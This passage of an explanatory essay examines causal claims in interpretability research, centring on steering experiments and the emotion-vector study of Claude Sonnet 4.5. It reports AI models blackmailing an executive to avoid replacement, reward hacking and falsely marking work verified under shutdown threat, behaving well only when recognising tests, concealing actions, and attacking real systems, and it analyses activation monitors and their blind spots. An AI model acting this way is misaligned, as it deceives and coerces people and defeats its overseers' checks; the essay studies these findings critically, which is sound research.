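where z is a kind of prompt, effect(z) is the average effect measured on that kind, and P*(z) is that kind's share of the new population. *Transportability*, a branch of causal inference, studies when such calculations are valid. This one requires that the intervention and the network stay the same, that every kind of prompt in the new population also appeared in the experiment, and that each kind responds as it did before. If some users write in Swahili and the experiment contained no Swahili, there is nothing to put in for effect(z), just as the aflatoxin trial on mice had no figures for people.

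Because the network is deterministic, it can respond differently to a kind of prompt in two populations only if that kind covers a different mix of prompts in each. For example, role-play prompts might be mostly short scenes in the test set and mostly long ones in use. Researchers can divide the prompts more finely, but they don't know in advance which divisions matter.

Knowing the mechanism helps predict how steering will affect new inputs. In the earlier example, later layers turn F into a refusal score of max(0, F − 3), so adding 4 to F raises the score by 4 if F starts at 6, by 3 if it starts at 2, and not at all if it starts at −2. Someone who knows this rule can measure F on new prompts and calculate what steering will do to each, which they couldn't do if they knew only that steering raised the score by 3.5 on average. Joshi and colleagues would like to use transportability theory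 to predict which prompts an edit will cover before anyone edits the model, but they list this as an open research question.

### How steering, probes and edits fare on new inputs

Many results have failed to generalize. Joshi and colleagues cite studies in which edits to a model's stored facts reverted when the question was paraphrased, steering vectors were badly calibrated on unfamiliar inputs, and probes failed when the data changed. In another study, a probe predicted a property accurately, but steering along the probe's direction did not reliably change the behaviour. Two edits that work separately also may not work when combined.

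Features from sparse autoencoders have not solved the problem. Google DeepMind's interpretability team expected classifiers built on such features to work better on unfamiliar data, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) reports that this turned out to be largely false.

The effect of steering can also reverse as the steering gets stronger. *TrustMI* (2026) steered six open models along a direction meant to control how much a model trusts its user. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded at each steering strength.

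| | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 1.1 | 7.6 | 14.3 | 16.2 | 9.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 7.1 | 20.8 | 33.6 | 42.0 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.6 | 4.1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 2.2 | 7.3 | 11.4 | 16.6 | 17.8 |

Negative steering made attacks less successful in every model. Positive steering was less predictable. At +2, attacks on the smaller Qwen model succeeded less often than with no steering, and the confidence intervals for the two rates do not overlap. The dips in the Llama models are small enough to be noise. Negative steering also reduced the larger OLMo model's task completion under attack, from 25.4 per cent without steering to 17.7 per cent at −2.

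The same vector can even have opposite effects in two similar situations. *Emotion steering moves cheat* describes one person's experiments on Gemma-2-2B. The model plays a coding assistant that has failed seven times and faces shutdown if it fails again. In one scenario, it can cheat by setting a variable that falsely marks its solution as verified. It cheated in 26 per cent of unsteered runs, 44 per cent of runs steered towards calm and confidence, and 4 per cent of runs steered away from them. In another scenario, it can cheat by copying answers from a file. There it cheated in 46 per cent of unsteered runs, but in only 8 per cent of runs steered towards calm and confidence and in none steered away from them.

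The probes in this project scored 0.80 to 0.90 at predicting cheating within a familiar condition, where chance is 0.5, but close to chance on a condition left out of training. Subtracting a probe's direction from the activations did not consistently reduce cheating either. Removing a single sparse autoencoder feature raised cheating by about 25 points, and so did adding it, which suggests that both edits simply disrupted the model.

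A direction built from stories about authorised and unauthorised actions did better. Steering against it lowered cheating by 5 to 45 points in seven of nine settings, and the model still completed a harmless control task every time. Steering had no effect when cheating meant adding a row to a database.

These figures deserve less weight than those from *TrustMI*. A language model labeled which runs counted as cheating, and its labels agreed only moderately with those of a second model. LessWrong, the forum where the write-up appeared, automatically rejected it under a rule against text written with language models.

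### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that representations of emotions causally influence what Claude Sonnet 4.5 does. The claim comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), which is a good test case because it proposes variables, intervenes on them and draws conclusions that matter for safety.

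The researchers began with 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, all with a character who feels that emotion. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged the residual stream over each one, starting at the 50th token. An emotion's vector is the average for its stories minus the average across all emotions. The researchers then removed the directions along which emotionally neutral text varies most, so the vectors would reflect fewer irrelevant differences.

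The vectors respond to more than emotional words. When a user reports taking the painkiller Tylenol, the "afraid" vector becomes more active as the stated dose rises to dangerous levels, although only the number in the prompt changes.

To study preferences, the researchers listed 64 activities and asked Claude to choose between them in all 4,032 ordered pairs. They converted the choices into Elo scores, the chess ratings that give each competitor one number based on its results against the others. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. They also asked Claude how it would feel about each activity and measured each vector's activation on the words describing that activity. Activation of the "blissful" vector had a correlation of 0.71 with the Elo scores, and activation of the "hostile" vector had a correlation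 of −0.74.

These are only correlations, so the researchers intervened. They split the activities into two halves, steered one by adding an emotion vector to the activations on its words, and left the other alone as a control. They tried 35 vectors, each at strength 0.5, meaning half the length of a typical activation vector at that layer. "Blissful" raised the steered activities by 212 Elo points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, an activity with a 212-point lead is expected to win 77 per cent of comparisons, and one with a 303-point deficit 15 per cent. Across the 35 vectors, the effect of steering with a vector correlated at 0.85 with that vector's original correlation with preference.

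This is good evidence that the vectors can change Claude's stated preferences. Vectors added at the same strength moved the scores in opposite directions, so a general disturbance cannot explain the result.

The correlation of 0.85 is weaker evidence than 35 independent tests would provide, because many of the vectors resemble each other. Adding "blissful" and adding another joyful vector may be almost the same experiment. The researchers also chose the 35 vectors to cover both positive and negative correlations with preference, and a wide spread tends to increase a correlation coefficient. Steering on the words of an option may also change how the model interprets that option. For example, the model may interpret an offer of help differently when "hostile" is active. Sofroniew and colleagues examine this possibility in an appendix.

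### Blackmail and cheating

The safety results come from a test in which Claude plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Anthropic's summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), reports a normal blackmail rate of 22 per cent across a set of such scenarios. Steering with "desperate" raised the rate, and steering with "calm" lowered it.

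*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that steering moved the figure up to 72 per cent in one direction and down to 0 in the other. It describes turning "desperate" up and "calm" down together, whereas Anthropic describes steering with each vector separately. A joint edit would not show that either vector can have this effect alone.

Other emotions had less consistent effects. Moderate "anger" steering increased blackmail, but at high strength the model told the whole company about the affair, losing its leverage. Reducing "nervous" also increased blackmail. These results count against the idea that negative emotions in general cause blackmail. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, likewise found that strengthening an emotion does not always move behaviour further in the same direction. Steering with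 random vectors of the same length would test more directly for the effects of general disruption.

In a second set of experiments, Claude had to solve programming tasks with impossible requirements. It could pass the tests only by exploiting a flaw in them, a form of cheating called *reward hacking*. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating, and fell once the cheat had passed the tests. Steering with "desperate" increased cheating, and steering with "calm" reduced it. When the researchers turned "calm" down, the model's text became frantic, with outbursts in capital letters. Turning "desperate" up increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the model's written reasoning stayed composed.

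### From steered behaviour to ordinary behaviour

Anthropic concludes that the model uses these representations and that they help shape its behaviour. This is a claim about ordinary runs, without steering, so the steering experiments support it only indirectly. They show that adding a large amount of the "blissful" representation changes the model's preferences, but not that the small amount already present in ordinary runs accounts for those preferences.

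The steering strength appears to have been much larger than the vector's natural activity. Hong's *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, which compares the original study with a replication on Llama 3.1 8B, reports that the "blissful" vector's values on the original activities ranged from about −0.02 to 0.04. It describes these values as cosine similarities, which give a vector's share of the length of the activations. If they are, a steering strength of 0.5 was about eight times the whole natural range, and the researchers applied it at several layers. The effect of steering this strongly would not necessarily shrink in proportion if the strength were reduced.

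A better test would stay within the natural range. Researchers could copy the "blissful" component from the run on a disliked activity into the run on a liked one, and measure how much of the preference disappears. For blackmail, they could set "desperate" to the value it has when Alex faces no threat, changing nothing else. If blackmail then fell from 22 per cent to 10, they could conclude that ordinary levels of "desperate" contribute to it in these scenarios. Adding "calm" is a different intervention, which may prevent blackmail without showing what caused it.

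Until someone runs such a test, the timing of "desperate" in the transcripts and the effect of steering together make the explanation plausible, but they do not show how much of the unsteered blackmail "desperate" accounts for, or whether blackmail requires it.

### Monitoring, control and the released model

Anthropic suggests that developers could monitor the vectors during training and deployment, and treat a spike in the "desperate" vector as an early warning. This could work even if the vector doesn't cause the behavior it warns of, but developers would first need evidence that the monitor predicts that behavior in cases that weren't used to build it. The published examples of spikes come from selected transcripts, so they don't provide that evidence.

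False alarms are likely because the vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that point. The "desperate" vector also became active while the model was reading the executive's pleading emails, before the model had done anything wrong. The rate of false alarms matters more as misbehaviour becomes rarer. Suppose a monitor flags 90 per cent of runs with blackmail and 5 per cent of runs without it. If 22 per cent of runs contain blackmail, as in these tests, about 84 per cent of the alarms are correct. If one run in a thousand contains blackmail, fewer than 2 per cent of the alarms are correct.

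The steered runs in which the model cheated calmly do not show that a monitor would catch such cheating in practice. The activations in those runs contained a warning that the text did not, but the researchers had put it there themselves. They would need to find "desperate" active in unsteered runs where the model cheats calmly.

The evidence for control is much better. In these scenarios, at the strengths tested, developers can raise or lower the rate of blackmail by steering. But they can't assume that more "calm" makes the model safer elsewhere. In tests on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, vectors for positive emotions increased destructive actions and vectors for negative emotions reduced them. Developers would also need to know how steering affects the model's ordinary work, as the OLMo figures show.

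The blackmail experiment was also limited to an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic says the released model rarely blackmails anyone. Further training changed the weights, so the two models are different causal systems even on identical prompts. The same vectors may well be present in both models, since Anthropic finds that they come mostly from the first stage of training, on ordinary text. But later training changes when they become active, and in this model it increased the activation of "gloomy" and reduced that of "enthusiastic".

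The effect would probably differ in size in the released model, even if the vector worked in the same way. The rise from 22 to 72 per cent in the snapshot multiplied the odds of blackmail by about nine. If the released model blackmailed in 1 per cent of runs, the same factor would raise this to only about 8 per cent. Measuring the effect in the released model would require repeating the experiment on it.

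### Emotions or situations?

Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on people under the influence of an emotion and caused by representations of emotion concepts. They stress that this does not imply any experience of emotion. The name is still a claim about what the vectors represent, and *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) offers a rival account.

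On this account, the model represents features of its situation, such as how few options remain, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone. People describe such situations in emotional language. Stories about desperation share predicaments as well as feelings, so averaging over them captures both. A vector named "desperate" might then partly represent running out of options, and steering with it would work because of that overlap. Both accounts predict that the vector will respond to desperate prompts, that it will resemble the vectors for similar emotions, and that steering with it will change behaviour.

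Peiris looks for differences in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document that Anthropic published about the model's abilities and risks. Several findings there suit the situational account:

- A vector for "perfectionist", which is a personality trait, reduced destructive actions much as the vector for "paranoia" did. Both might make the model treat the situation as risky.
- While the model tried to prove something unprovable, "desperate" rose, then fell when the model settled on a trivial version of the problem. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as it presented a proof that was wrong.
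- In two cases the model hid what it was doing. The card reports sparse autoencoder features for concealment and avoiding suspicion in those cases, but no results for emotion vectors.

The first finding is the most persuasive. The second is weaker than Peiris suggests, because people are often satisfied with wrong answers. Peiris also argues that if desperation caused the cheating, the steered model should have sounded desperate. That doesn't follow, since a state can affect a choice without affecting the tone of the text.

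Peiris proposes running the emotion vectors on the cases of concealment. If they stayed flat while the concealment features were active, a monitor based on emotions would miss some of the most worrying behaviour. This test of monitoring is useful and easy to run, but it would not show what drives cheating on impossible tasks, which might have a different cause. For those tasks, Peiris would check whether features for reward hacking become active before "desperate" or at the same time. If so, Peiris would treat desperation as a mere correlate. But a hopeless situation could come first and still lead to cheating by causing desperation.

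Researchers could separate the two accounts by intervening on the features in each. They could lower "desperate" to its level on a solvable task while holding fixed the features that represent the lack of options, then do the reverse. If only the first edit reduced cheating, the emotional description would be the better one. If only the second did, "desperate" would be a proxy. This test requires features for the situation that do not simply overlap with the emotion vectors, so researchers would again have to choose their variables first.

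The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross accept that Claude represents emotion concepts but deny that it has functional emotions. They argue that an emotion in people also reorganises how the mind works, for example by narrowing attention and speeding up decisions, whereas steering changes only what the model writes. They are right that an effect on output does not establish such a reorganisation. But they go too far in saying that the model has no narrowing of attention. The attention weights in a transformer depend on the activations, so steering could change them, and researchers could measure this directly. For now, the evidence supports the claim that a direction derived from stories about desperation increases blackmail in these tests, and shortening this to "desperation causes blackmail" adds an interpretation.

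### Replications on small models

Other researchers have reproduced the arrangement of the vectors more successfully than their effects. In the original study, the main axis of variation among the vectors had a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, found peak correlations of 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B, using only nine stories per emotion. Results for a second axis, emotional intensity, depended on the stories. Its peak correlation with human ratings was 0.45 with stories written by Gemma and 0.21 with stories written by Apertus, compared with 0.66 in Claude. Neither this study nor *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026), which examined Gemma-2-27B, tested steering.

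Sofroniew and colleagues did not find the arrangement surprising, and expected that a much simpler model of word meanings might show something similar. Reproducing the arrangement therefore gives little evidence about whether the vectors affect behaviour.

Hong tested steering on Llama 3.1 8B with the full set of 205,200 stories. The table compares the results, with "content" instead of "blissful" as the positive example for Llama.

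| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the positive vector with preference | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Correlation of "hostile" with preference | −0.74 | −0.71 |
| Change in Elo after steering with the positive vector | +212 | −4.6 |
| Change in Elo after steering with "hostile" | −303 | +0.7 |
| Correlation between the two measures across 35 vectors | 0.85 | −0.96 |

The correlations with preference are almost identical, but steering has tiny effects on Llama, and only 3 of the 35 vectors moved the scores in the expected direction. Predicting the effects of steering from the correlations would therefore have given the wrong sign for most vectors.

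Hong takes the strong negative correlation to confirm a causal structure and attributes its reversed sign to Llama's safety training. On this account, positive emotions make Llama reject unsafe activities more firmly, which lowers the average. But an earlier, smaller version of the experiment on the same model gave a correlation of +0.87, with the expected sign for all ten vectors tested, and safety training cannot explain a difference between two experiments on one model. Hong also attributes the small effects to Llama's narrower range of Elo scores, but that range is only 3.6 times narrower than Claude's, while the effect of the positive vector is 46 times smaller. Hong steered at a single layer and the original researchers at several, which may explain part of the gap.

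The project on Gemma-2-2B also differs from the original, since steering towards calm and confidence increased one form of cheating. None of this refutes the finding about Claude, a far larger model, but the causal claim is still about Claude, not about language models in general.

### Is usefulness enough?

Some researchers would say that it doesn't matter what the "desperate" vector represents, provided that it helps to make models safer. Nanda and colleagues say their team at Google DeepMind has given up on completely reverse-engineering networks. They now practise *pragmatic interpretability*, choosing problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measuring progress on *proxy tasks*, which are objective tests that stand in for the real goal. They spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders on measures such as reconstruction error, and think they would have learned more by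 testing whether the features were useful for anything.

Their leading example also involves Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's tests before its release, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0 per cent, apparently because the model had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a vector for this recognition, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8 per cent of cases. The researchers did not need a complete account of the model to discover that the tests had stopped working.

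Yet reading the 8 per cent as a warning about real use relies on the causal assumption that the steered model in a test resembles the unsteered model outside one. If subtracting the vector also weakened the model's general caution, the subtraction could have caused the misbehaviour it seemed to reveal. Checking for this requires the same controls as any other claim about steering.

Joshi and colleagues give the pragmatists a similar reply. Success on a proxy task supports a conclusion about the real goal only if it rules out other explanations that would fail for the real goal. They see the failure of feature-based probes on new data as an example, because the training data did not determine which features ought to generalise. They argue that identifiability would let researchers know which assumption to check and what failure to expect if that assumption is false.

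The reply is correct about inference, but it does not show that every useful tool needs such a guarantee. A company that tests its monitor every week on newly labelled conversations from its own users can tell whether the monitor still works without knowing why it works. Joshi and colleagues suggest that different tasks need different degrees of identification. A classifier needs only a representation in which a straight boundary separates the two classes. Steering may need only the right subspace, but editing a fact requires isolating the individual element. The case for understanding is strongest where nobody can collect labelled examples, as with a rare catastrophe or a model that does not exist yet.

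Anthropic has moved some way towards the pragmatic position. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the company's interpretability team used to focus on a long-term effort to understand networks fully, and now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading that reasoning catches less. Monitors that inspect activations could catch what it misses.

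*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced *natural language autoencoders*, in which one language model turns an activation into a written description and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward descriptions that are faithful to what the model being studied is doing. The tool still helped auditors of Claude Opus 4.6 find cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so, and the auditors confirmed these cases by independent methods. An auditor can use a description as a lead to check without first settling whether it is true.

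Lindsey gives another reason for the change of priorities, and this one makes causal questions harder to avoid. Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic wants to find the root causes and explain them to the public. An investigator who says that a model acted this way because it believed it was in a test is making a counterfactual claim about a single run, and a good record of predicting such incidents would not establish that claim.

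## How these claims differ from causal claims in other sciences

Researchers in medicine, economics and neuroscience have been looking for root causes, and working out what they can conclude from their evidence, for far longer than interpretability researchers have. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare experiments on networks with drugs that target one receptor, stimulation of one part of the brain and the removal of single genes, though they acknowledge major differences. Some of those differences make it easier to draw causal conclusions about networks, and others make it harder.

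### Three studies to compare

Suppose a trial randomly assigns 10,000 patients to a heart drug and 10,000 others to a placebo. Within a year, 800 patients on the drug and 1,000 on the placebo have died. As *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* explains, random assignment removes *confounding*, the distortion that arises when something else affects both who gets a treatment and how well they do.

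Economists often have to do without such a trial. If people who take a town's training course later earn more than those who don't, the reason may be that they were more motivated. But if the course had too few places and the town drew lots, an economist can compare the winners with the losers. Suppose 80 per cent of the winners took the course, 20 per cent of the losers got in some other way, and the winners later earned £1,200 a year more on average. Winning raised attendance by 60 percentage points, so the estimated effect of the course is £1,200/0.6 = £2,000 a year. Economists call the draw an *instrumental variable*. The estimate relies on several assumptions, above all that winning affects earnings only by getting people onto the course. It also applies only to people whose attendance depended on the draw.

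Schrouff, Raccah and colleagues (2020) report the brain-stimulation experiment in *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing*. The eight participants were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes on the surface of their brains. They looked at a face while the researchers passed a current through particular sites or, as a control, only pretended to. Stimulation sometimes distorted the face, and one patient said that one eye "became someone else's". Of 52 sites in the fusiform area, on the underside of the brain, 24 had responded more to faces than to other images. Stimulation caused distortions at 6 of those 24 sites (25 per cent) and at 3 of the other 28 (11 per cent), but with so few sites the difference could easily be chance. Location predicted distortions better, since all nine sites that produced them were among the 31 towards the back of the area.

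| | Drug trial | Training course | Brain stimulation | Edit to a feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the researcher changes | Who gets the drug | Nothing, but a draw changes who attends | The current at an electrode | The activations along a direction |
| Comparison | Other patients | Other applicants | The same patient without the current | The same prompt without the edit |
| A typical rival explanation | The groups differed by chance | Winning helped in some other way | The current spread to other tissue | The edit changed something else too |
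| What defines the variable | A chemical formula | A record of attendance | A place in the brain and a test of its responses | The analyst's choice of direction |
| Where the result holds without further argument | Among the trial's patients, on average | Among applicants whose attendance depended on the draw | At the stimulated sites | In every exact copy of the model, on the same prompts |

### What a network makes easier

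Most causal research has to deal with possible hidden common causes. *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation* (Papineau, 2025) gives the example of a correlation between anxiety and high blood pressure, which may exist because anxiety raises blood pressure or because social class affects both. Researchers disagree about how far they can rule out common causes. According to Papineau, epidemiologists and social scientists tend to think that measuring the right variables is often enough, enthusiasts for evidence-based medicine trust only randomised trials, and econometricians are somewhere in between.

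This worry disappears when a researcher edits a network directly. The runs with and without the edit start from the same prompt and the same weights, so they share every earlier cause, including any that nobody has thought of. Randomisation is weaker. *Psychedelic-assisted therapy as a complex intervention* points out that it balances two groups only in expectation over many trials, so one small trial may still be lopsided. It also names four assumptions behind a randomised trial. A network meets the first three almost automatically:

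- *Exchangeability* means that the two groups would have done equally well under the same treatment. In a network, the same prompt is on both sides of the comparison.
- *Non-interference* means that one participant's treatment does not affect another's outcome. Vaccines violate this because they also protect the neighbours. Separate runs of a network with fixed weights do not affect each other.
- *Positivity* means that every kind of participant could have received either treatment. A researcher can make any edit on any prompt, including edits that produce values no prompt would.
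- *Consistency* requires a treatment that is well enough defined for its different versions not to matter. A 50-milligram pill meets this well, but "setting the feature to 5" does not, because several different edits fit the description.

Comparing runs of the same prompt with and without an edit also lets researchers draw conclusions about individual cases, which a drug trial cannot support. The 200 fewer deaths in the drug trial could mean that the drug saved 200 people and harmed nobody, or that it saved 1,000 and killed 800. Researchers cannot tell which from the death counts, because they never see the same patient both with and without the drug. Exact reruns show both outcomes for every prompt, so researchers can list the prompts on which an edit changed the answer.

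Knowing a network's equations allows researchers to prove that something has no effect, even though the equations alone do not explain the network's behaviour. If the only path from a direction to the output runs through a matrix that maps the direction to zero, the direction cannot affect the output on any prompt. Such a proof differs in kind from the result of a drug trial, which can show that an effect is probably small, but never that it is exactly zero for everyone.

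The ability to set and read every internal value of a network is closer to a difference of degree. Brain stimulation rarely stays where researchers apply it. *Causal Inferences in Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation Research* describes how a magnetic pulse aimed at one area can act through another, either because the electric field reaches the second area or because the two are connected. *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation* reports a patient in whom stimulating four face-selective regions reduced the response to faces in distant regions of both hemispheres. Schrouff and colleagues suspect that current also spread in their study, from the three non-selective sites where stimulation distorted faces to neighboring selective sites.

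Editing one feature also changes any feature that overlaps with it, but a researcher can calculate by how much. The researcher can also record every later activation and freeze any of them to see which ones carry the effect. This lets network researchers trace an effect step by step, while neuroscientists, for now, usually have to guess some of the steps. Better electrodes would let neuroscientists trace more of them.

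### What a network makes harder

A feature is a separate thing only because someone picked out a direction, whereas drugs and electrodes exist whether or not anyone analyses the data. This is a difference of degree, because other sciences construct variables too. Economists decide who counts as unemployed, and Schrouff and colleagues had to decide what counts as face-selective. Of the 357 sites they recorded from, 48 were selective when they compared human faces with other images, but 38 were when they compared all faces, including animal faces, with everything else. But the electrodes stayed in the same place under either definition, so another team could stimulate the same spot and ignore the label.

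*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers worry too much about which set of features is the correct one. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is the true one, and they can treat a neuron's firing as a single step in one explanation and as a mechanism of ion channels in another. On this view, differences in how sparse autoencoders split features are a problem only if we assume that there is one correct set of features.

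The best description depends on its purpose, but descriptions of neurons and of ion channels fit together because ion channels are parts of neurons. Features from two autoencoders of the same size need not fit together in this way, since neither set has to consist of parts of the other. A researcher therefore can't assume that a finding about one paper's "refusal feature" applies to another's, a problem that doesn't arise with two trials of the same compound.

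Doctors can also confirm a heart attack with an electrical trace, a blood test and a scan, which seldom go wrong for the same reason. Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors all work from the same activations, and often from text that a language model wrote or labelled. If all three link a direction to desperation, the same error may affect them all. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that even the results of a single method, activation patching, vary with how researchers corrupt the prompt and score the output. This difference from medicine is also one of degree, and new instruments could reduce it. Until then, these problems weaken the inference from "this direction changed" to "the model became more desperate".

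Neuroscientists also have trouble with that last step. *Cognitive Neuroscience and Causal Inference* accepts that stimulation studies justify claims that one brain state affects another, but asks whether they also justify claims about mental states. Similarly, in a neural network, it is much easier to show that one activation affects another than that either is an emotion.

A causal finding about one model also may not apply to another. People are similar enough for a drug to work in patients who were never in the trial, and for neuroscientists to look for face-selective sites in much the same place in different brains. But neuron 412 in one model has no counterpart in a model trained separately. Copies of the same model are identical, however, so a result from one copy holds for all of them on the same inputs, which is never true of patients.

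*Transporting* explains that epidemiologists distinguish *generalisability*, which concerns extending a result to the wider population from which a sample came, from *transportability*, which concerns extending it to a partly or completely different population. Extending a claim from one model to its successor is a hard case of transport because the equations have changed as well as the inputs. Economists face the same problem when a policy that worked in one country or decade fails in the next. A claim about an algorithm may still hold in the next model when a claim about a direction does not. Hu and colleagues cite work in which the algorithm a circuit carried out stayed fairly consistent across training and model sizes, while the components that carried it out changed.

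Finally, researchers have little background theory for predicting where a feature's effect should hold. In medicine, trials don't supply this knowledge either. *Randomised trials in context* notes that Cartwright makes this point about both treatments and development programmes. Rothwell (2006), in *Factors That Can Affect the External Validity of Randomised Controlled Trials*, says that judging where a result applies takes clinical rather than statistical expertise, and often a detailed understanding of the disease.

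Doctors have some of that understanding. *When randomization is not enough* discusses beta-blockers, heart drugs on which randomised trials have disagreed. Following Cartwright, it describes the drugs as having stable capacities, such as lowering the heart's demand for oxygen, which benefit patients only in suitable conditions. A doctor can ask whether a new patient meets those conditions, but a developer who has steered a model away from blackmail with a "calm" vector has no comparable theory of what the vector will do when the model edits a database.

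*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that such a theory is coming and that it could explain how mechanisms develop during training. It also notes that interpretability researchers do not yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description. Without such a theory, researchers have to test each new setting separately, a disadvantage that will shrink if the theory arrives.

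### Does neuroscience have the same problems?

Hu and colleagues put more weight on the similarities. They argue that both fields repeatedly face the same gaps between evidence and mechanism, and that neuroscience faced them first. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts singing immediately, but destroying the region disrupts singing only temporarily. Sudden silencing also disturbs downstream circuits, which makes the region look more important than it is. Ablating a component of a neural network can instead make it look less important than it is, when later components compensate for the loss.

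Their second case shows how neuroscientists can get past this difficulty. While mice wait to make a movement, activity on both sides of a motor area predicts what they will do. Each side might maintain this activity alone, both might hold a copy, or each might depend on the other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but soon recovered. When they silenced both, it had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. Hu and colleagues conclude that either side can maintain the plan and restore the other. Silencing components separately and together exposes backups in an artificial neural network in the same way.

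A study of a much simpler machine suggests that those experiments would have been needed even with full access. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the chip from an early Atari games console. They knew how all 3,510 transistors were connected and could record or disable any of them. They disabled each in turn and checked whether three games would still start. Removing any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any of 1,565 others made no difference. Removing some of the rest stopped only one game, which might lead a careless researcher to conclude that a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong.

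Jonas and Kording call this finding grossly misleading, because the transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, and a different game might need different transistors. None of their other analyses produced the account of the chip that engineering students learn. Geiger and colleagues make a similar point by imagining scientists who can record and alter anything in a brain. Many writers have argued that such scientists would still be far from explaining thought. Geiger and colleagues observe that researchers already have this kind of access to artificial networks but still have to work out which variables to use.

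The argument shows that access to a system is not enough to understand it, but access still matters. "Without this transistor, Donkey Kong does not start" is true, and Jonas and Kording could establish it with certainty, but it would be a mistake to infer the transistor's job from it. They add that disabling transistors might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, which is hard to arrange in an animal. Researchers who study language models can come closer to isolating an operation because they can write prompts that differ in only one respect.

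Jonas and Kording also mention a strict test of understanding: describing what a part does so accurately that an artificial replacement would work in its place. In a network, a researcher can write the replacement and run it. An injured brain can also reorganise itself while scientists are studying it, whereas a network's weights stay fixed, so researchers can try one intervention after another on the same system. Choosing a description is a problem in both fields, but network researchers can test a proposed description much more thoroughly.

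### A reporting rule from econometrics

Econometricians cannot usually test their assumptions so directly, and they habitually state them. According to Lin and Liu, an econometrics paper that claims a causal effect opens with a section that names its *identification strategy*, the reason for thinking that the data show the effect and not something else. For the training course, the strategy is to use the draw, and the assumptions include that the draw was fair and that winning it brought no other benefit. Readers can then dispute a particular assumption instead of the whole paper.

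Lin and Liu want interpretability papers to do the same whenever they make causal claims. They propose five requirements:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is about cause or only association.
2. If it is causal, name the identification strategy there.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing each.
4. For each core assumption, give a test, an analysis of what happens if it is false, or a finding that would count against it.
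5. Discuss how the conclusions change if the main assumptions fail.

Their slogan is "Validation is not identification". A large effect from a patch, for example, is a validation result, but it does not show that the effect travelled through the pathway the paper describes. They would want the well-known study of how GPT-2 completes sentences with the right name to state that the circuit includes every relevant pathway, that patching does not activate a parallel one, and that a difference in logits captures the behaviour.

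Researchers who reply that their work is engineering can avoid the requirement by dropping the causal language. Others may fear that the sections will turn into boilerplate. Lin and Liu suggest telling reviewers to look for real tests, but the worry is serious because a list of unchecked assumptions may make a weak claim look rigorous.

### What the audits found

To show that the rule is needed, Lin and Liu ran two main audits. In the first, one coder examined ten papers that Lin and Liu had deliberately picked to cover four areas of the field. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some assumptions in passing. None included what the coder counted as a test that could falsify the causal claim, although three had a partial substitute. Five treated a validation result as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three did so in part. The other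 two clearly separated them, and both were about how such methods fail.

In the second audit, two people independently coded 30 papers. The table shows how often they agreed. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. A kappa of 0 means they agreed as often as guessing would produce, and 1 means they agreed perfectly.

| What they judged | Same answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of claim the abstract makes | 80% | 0.56 |
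| Whether the paper discloses its assumptions | 57% | 0.26 |
| Whether it offers a test that could falsify the claim | 77% | 0.52 |
| Whether it substitutes validation for identification | 77% | 0.43 |

Lin and Liu again report that no paper had a section dedicated to assumptions. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as venue and year. Such a section would be in the main text, so they would probably have found none even if every paper had one. Only the first audit provides real evidence on this point, and its ten hand-picked papers cannot show how common the omission is.

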